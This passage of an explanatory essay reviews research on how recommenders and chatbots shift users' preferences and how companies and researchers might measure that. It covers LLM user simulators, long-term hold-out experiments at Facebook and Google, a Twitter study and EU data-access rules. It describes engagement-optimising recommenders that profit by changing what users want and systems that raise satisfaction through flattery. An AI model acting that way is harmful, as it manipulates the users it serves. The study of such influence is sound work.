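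Studies of belief change come closer to measuring lasting influence. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant. When the models were given a participant's true initial view, five of the six had no significant bias towards either side, but their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When they had to infer the initial view from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed to reproduce the final views.

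The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. People usually kept their views and occasionally changed them a lot. The models also leaned towards neutral answers, and their rankings of the most convincing comments had almost no relation to those of the people they imitated. A simulation with these biases could predict a mild shift in everyone's views when the real policy would leave most people unchanged and change a few drastically.

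*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias when 12 models imitated 341 participants in an earlier study of political beliefs. After seeing other people's views, the models changed their answers more than the participants did, and 11 of the 12 followed those views more closely, eight of them significantly so. The correlation between a model's initial belief and its human counterpart's never exceeded 0.31. These were open models given short descriptions of each person, so models with richer data might do better.

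Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift". In a long simulation, each belief becomes the starting point for the next, so the beliefs become less realistic even if the first came from real people. They did not run such a simulation, but their finding that models need accurate starting points makes the drift likely. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting method feeds simulated choices back in the same way, so its errors can also accumulate.

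Simulated users are also easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators volunteered details early and rarely complained. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made one simulator more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

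Simulated users behave differently from real ones, and using larger models does not reliably narrow the gap. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations with chatbots into 500 types of user behaviour and compared how often each type occurred. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, two groups of real users differed by 0.03 on coding tasks, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by about 0.25. In some model families, larger models were not consistently closer to real users. A mixture of two simulators with different strengths was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

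These gaps matter more when designers train a system on the simulator. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports a simulator whose users act in a realistic daily context. It calls for more realism, especially for optimising policies that influence users over time rather than comparing fixed recommenders. A chatbot trained on simulated users who never complain gets no signal when it annoys them, and one trained on simulated users who are too easily persuaded may learn arguments that fail on real people.

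### What an accurate user model makes possible

Better user models would reduce these errors, but they would also make users easier to exploit. Carroll and colleagues used the same learned model to train a recommender for engagement alone, which reached a true total of 3.36, and one whose objective included the safe shifts, which reached 15.52. Accuracy also helped the engagement-only recommender, which obtained engagement of 7.49 when trained on the synthetic users themselves and 6.40 when trained on the imperfect model. But the model's inaccuracy did not protect users, because the recommender trained on it also served their initial and natural preferences less well.

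A company could restrict the model of preference shifts to the staff who evaluate recommenders and keep it from those who train them. This would also avoid the circularity of evaluating a recommender with the same model used to train it. But the company would have to give up penalised training, which uses the model to calculate the penalty. A recommender that learns from logs could also still discover profitable shifts without access to the model.

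## Measuring effects on real users

Neither simulations nor a rise in user satisfaction can show whether a service has changed its users. Users who give higher ratings after six months may be getting better recommendations, or they may have changed to suit the recommendations they get. Ashton and Franklin describe two effects that could combine to change users in this way. Recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items even more popular, and people tend to like what they see often. Users then become more alike and easier to predict, even if nobody intended it.

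### The same recommendations, two groups of raters

In an invented example, a video service shows the same recommendations to everyone except a group chosen at random at the start, who see none. The exposed users rate the recommended videos from 0 to 100, and their average rating rises from 60 in January to 80 in July. In July, the unexposed group rates the same videos that the exposed users have just rated at 80, and gives them an average of 55.

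| Average rating | Expected if only the videos improved | Expected if only the users changed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed users, January videos | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Exposed users, July videos | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Unexposed users, July videos | 80 | 60 | 55 |

The service needs the last row to rule out the first explanation, because the other rows fit both explanations equally well. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, and both rated the same videos in the same month, so six months of exposure caused the 25-point gap, provided the groups are large and few people have left. Suppose the unexposed group would still rate the January videos at 60. Then, by that group's standards, the videos have become 5 points worse, and the 20-point rise is a gain of 25 from the change in the raters minus a loss of 5 from the change in the videos.

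The gap doesn't show whether the raters acquired a taste for these videos, learned enough to follow more difficult ones, or became more generous with their ratings. The service could ask the exposed users to rate the January videos again. If they now give those videos 85, they have probably become more generous in general. If they still give them 60, the change is specific to the kind of video the service now recommends.

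These numbers don't show whether the change was good. A course on opera might produce them because its students have learned to hear things that other people miss, but so might a service that has drawn its users into watching other people gamble.

### Long-term hold-out groups

A hold-out group is a set of users whom a company leaves out of a change for a long time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Facebook has kept since 2013. Facebook uses a calculation on each new user's ID number to assign 0.5 per cent of users to a feed without adverts, and they stay in the group for as long as they use Facebook.

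In 2022, the team surveyed 53,083 people from both groups in 13 countries. Each person was offered between 5 and 100 dollars to deactivate their account for a month. The team later made the offer for real to a few of those who accepted, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. From the answers, the team estimated the price at which half of each group would refuse, which was 31.04 dollars for people with adverts and 31.95 dollars for people without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a true difference of 3.18 dollars or more.

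People with adverts put almost the same price on Facebook as people without them, but spent 9.4 per cent less time on it. A company that judged the adverts by time spent would have concluded that they made the service worse.

This design measures the total effect of the adverts. At the time of the survey, one group was still seeing them and the other was not, so the answers reflect both the feed people had that week and any way that years of adverts had changed them. The two effects could also cancel out. For example, adverts might make the feed more annoying while people learned to ignore them. In the video example, the service avoided this problem by having both groups rate the same videos.

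### Giving both groups the same treatment

Google's engineers used this approach to study how people learn to overlook adverts on its search page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains the method. The engineers first show two groups of users the same page, to check that the groups start out alike. Then, usually for about three months, one group sees a changed page, for instance with more adverts, while the other sees the ordinary page. Finally, both groups see the same page again, so any difference between them must come from what they experienced before.

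Suppose people shown extra adverts click on 8 of every 100 they see, and people shown the ordinary page click on 10. In the final period, the first group clicks on 9 and the second still clicks on 10. About half of the original difference was therefore learned inattention, and the rest came from the extra adverts themselves, which may have been less relevant. Continuing the final period would also show how long the inattention lasts.

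Hohnhold and colleagues found that they couldn't measure users' learning by comparing the first month of an experiment with the last, though this would be simpler. Other updates to the page and seasonal changes can affect clicks more than the learning does, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

With a final period, the engineers had to wait months for any result. So each day they also picked a new group at random from the people who normally saw the ordinary page, and showed them the extra adverts for that day only. This let the engineers make the comparison from the video example every day, between people who had seen extra adverts for weeks and people who were seeing them for the first time or nearly so.

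In ten experiments of this kind, people's willingness to click on adverts moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more likely to click after seeing or clicking on relevant adverts that led to good pages, and less likely after poor ones. Partly because of these results, Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search page over two years.

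The experiments are good evidence that a system can change how people respond to it, and that a short test can miss the change. But they concern attention to adverts, and someone who has learned to skip adverts may still want the same things as before. Google also assigned browser cookies, rather than people, to the groups. Someone who deletes cookies or uses several devices may end up in both groups, which would make the measured effect too small.

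A recommender is harder to test this way because the same algorithm recommends different things to people with different histories. If one group has watched politics for three months, the two groups will still see different videos after both switch to the same recommender. Both groups would need the same list of videos, or a recommender that ignores everything it learned during the experiment. Even a chronological feed may not be enough, because people may keep following accounts that the algorithm led them to, as they did on X.

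A test of unaided performance is also a common treatment, because nobody gets help. The racing study used one when all three groups drove alone. For preferences, the equivalent would be to let everyone choose from a complete, unranked catalogue. Testing people again a few days later would help distinguish a lasting change from the brief confusion of losing a familiar tool.

### Randomising within one person

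A company can also compare a person with themselves. Suppose a walking app decides at random each morning whether to send a reminder. Over two months, the user receives about 30 reminders and walks an average of 1,000 more steps on days with a reminder than on days without. Because the days are chosen at random, the weather and the user's job don't bias the comparison. People differ greatly in how much they walk, but those differences don't affect a comparison within one person, so the company may learn something from a single user.

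The comparison works for effects that fade quickly. If each reminder also added 500 steps on the following day, the app would still measure a difference of 1,000, because yesterday's toss doesn't affect today's. It could measure the other 500 by comparing days that follow a reminder with days that don't.

But if each reminder permanently added 10 steps to the user's daily habit, the user would be walking 300 steps further every day after 30 reminders. Step counts would rise equally on days with and without reminders, so comparing days assigned by coin toss would show almost nothing about the new habit. Measuring it would require a comparison with other users who had received no reminders. Randomising within one person is therefore suited to measuring effects on workload, attention and mood, while measuring a lasting preference shift requires separate groups.

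### What to count as a good result

A well-designed comparison still needs a measure, and the system being tested can influence all of the usual ones.

| Measure | What it records | How it can improve without better service |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | What people do in the moment | Clickbait, prominent placement or fewer alternatives |
| Immediate satisfaction | How people feel straight afterwards | Flattery or lower expectations |
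| Later regret | Whether people wish they had chosen differently | New preferences that make the regret disappear |
| Stated preferences | What people say they want | Familiarity, or false information about their own views |
| Price for giving up the service | How much people would miss it | Loss of the skills or contacts that could replace it |
| Behavioural test | What people choose or can do under fixed conditions | Habits that carry over into the test |

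Users' regret is a good measure of some kinds of influence but not others. Someone who spent an evening on clickbait may say the next morning that they regret it. Derek, who hates being a poet, would regret the encouragement. But Bob, once converted by conspiracy videos, would not regret watching them and would only wish he had seen them sooner.

The price people ask for giving up a service has a similar weakness. People who have lost skill by relying on a machine would demand more money to give up the machine, and a survey would record their lost skill as an increase in the machine's value.

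Disagreement between measures is informative. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found one such disagreement in a field study of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, along with the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. A browser extension hid the page during collection so that participants would not read the posts just before rating them. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

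Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service when the algorithm chooses their posts than when they see the newest posts first. But the participants rated the algorithm's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological list, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The posts the algorithm chose also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about the other political side.

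The divergence is therefore clear for political posts but not for Twitter as a whole. Both measures were also taken at one moment, so the difference between them doesn't show that the algorithm had changed anyone's preferences. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological list was not a true no-action baseline, since the algorithm had probably influenced whom people followed.

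No direct replication of the study by Milli and colleagues appears to have been published. A separate audit of Twitter by Bouchaud and colleagues, which the study cites, also found that the algorithm favoured emotional posts. That supports the study's result about content, but not the one about what users want.

Ranking by stated preferences would not be a neutral remedy. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by the participants' own answers, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new ranking removed posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With only about 20 posts per person, the team could not test whether people would have accepted more civil posts from their opponents.

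Several measures can improve together because a user's preferences have changed, so agreement between them is weak reassurance. The converted Bob clicks on conspiracy videos, enjoys them, feels no regret and asks for more. The change in his preferences improved all four measures, and adding another survey question would not help. The service would still need to compare him with someone like the original Bob.

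### Time, dropout and other people

Measuring slow effects takes long experiments, and few companies are patient enough to run them. Google's experiments took about three months each, and the engineers had so few that they struggled to fit a predictive model. In the Facebook study, the typical participant had been a member for more than 11 years. Few services have kept a random group of users separate for that long, and a company that starts now will have to wait more than a decade to do the same.

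When dissatisfied users leave a service, its average rating can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of its users rate it at 40 and half at 80, for an average of 60. If everyone in the first half leaves, the average rises to 80. A hold-out group doesn't solve this by itself, because the service would be comparing the satisfied users who stayed with a full cross-section of people. The service has to follow everyone it originally assigned to either group, including those who left, and perhaps pay them to answer.

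Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not survey people who had left Facebook, so they checked whether adverts had driven people away. Users in the group with adverts had been members for slightly longer, which is evidence against that idea. The team then added imaginary long-standing members to the group without adverts until the typical length of membership was equal. The difference in price stayed insignificant whether they assumed that these members valued Facebook at the lowest level or the highest. Refusals could also have biased the results, since only about 4 per cent of the people who saw the invitation answered the offer. The team weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting works only for characteristics that Facebook records.

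Friends' opinions are only one of the ways people affect one another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if everyone stopped seeing adverts, the products on sale, their prices and the content on Facebook could all change. An experiment on 0.5 per cent of users doesn't measure these changes. An algorithm that rewards angry posts may also lead people to write more of them, and those posts then reach users in the comparison group.

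Getting consent is difficult too, because telling people exactly what an experiment is testing could change how they behave. One compromise is to ask for general consent first and explain the purpose afterwards. Facebook's users entered the advert experiment automatically when they joined, and were asked to consent only to the survey and the offer. No ethics board reviewed the study. The case for explicit consent is stronger when an experiment adds an influence that might be harmful than when it removes one. A company that suspects its recommender narrows people's interests can learn much the same from switching the recommender off for some users as from strengthening it for others.

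### What outsiders can examine in 2026

Most of these designs need the company's cooperation. Five of the seven researchers in the Facebook study worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, at the time, and the paper gives time spent only as a relative figure for confidentiality reasons. Google's engineers published their method and main findings, but companies decide which experiments to disclose.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers some rights to data from services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that companies have had to give eligible researchers access to publicly visible data since 2023. Since October 2025, researchers who pass a stricter check can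 also apply through national regulators for non-public data.

X resisted even the first kind of access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that it accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company 120 million euros, partly for restricting this access. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation free access until the end of June, to study risks around the Hungarian elections. In July, the Commission accepted X's promises to allow automated collection of public data, speed up its checks and provide free access. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) warns that only new applications will show whether X keeps these promises.

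Access to non-public data matters more for measuring influence, and it has barely begun. Most of the large services have their EU base in Ireland, whose regulator published guidance in February 2026. When the law firm Matheson later reviewed the procedure in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the regulator had not yet ordered any company to hand over such data and had reportedly rejected one application.

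The Commission recently extended its list to chatbots, adding ChatGPT in August 2026, as Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act*. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT can search the web and the law has no category for AI services, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Because chatbot conversations are private, researchers will depend mainly on the slower procedure to study them, or on users who share their own.

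In *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) argues that a platform's data can show what its system did but not how that affected people, so even complete records would be insufficient. The interfaces that companies provide for research also leave out about half of what users see in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Users can request their own data and donate it to researchers, but this data can have gaps too. TikTok's files, for example, contain links to videos but not the videos themselves, and the links expire.

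Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting users directly. A browser extension can record a feed, as in the Twitter study, or reorder it, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. Such studies usually last days or weeks and include only people willing to install the software. A company's records of its own long-term hold-out groups would cover years, and researchers could apply for them under the new procedure if the records bear on a systemic risk. But Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no right to run experiments, so they can't get such records from a company that never kept a hold-out group.
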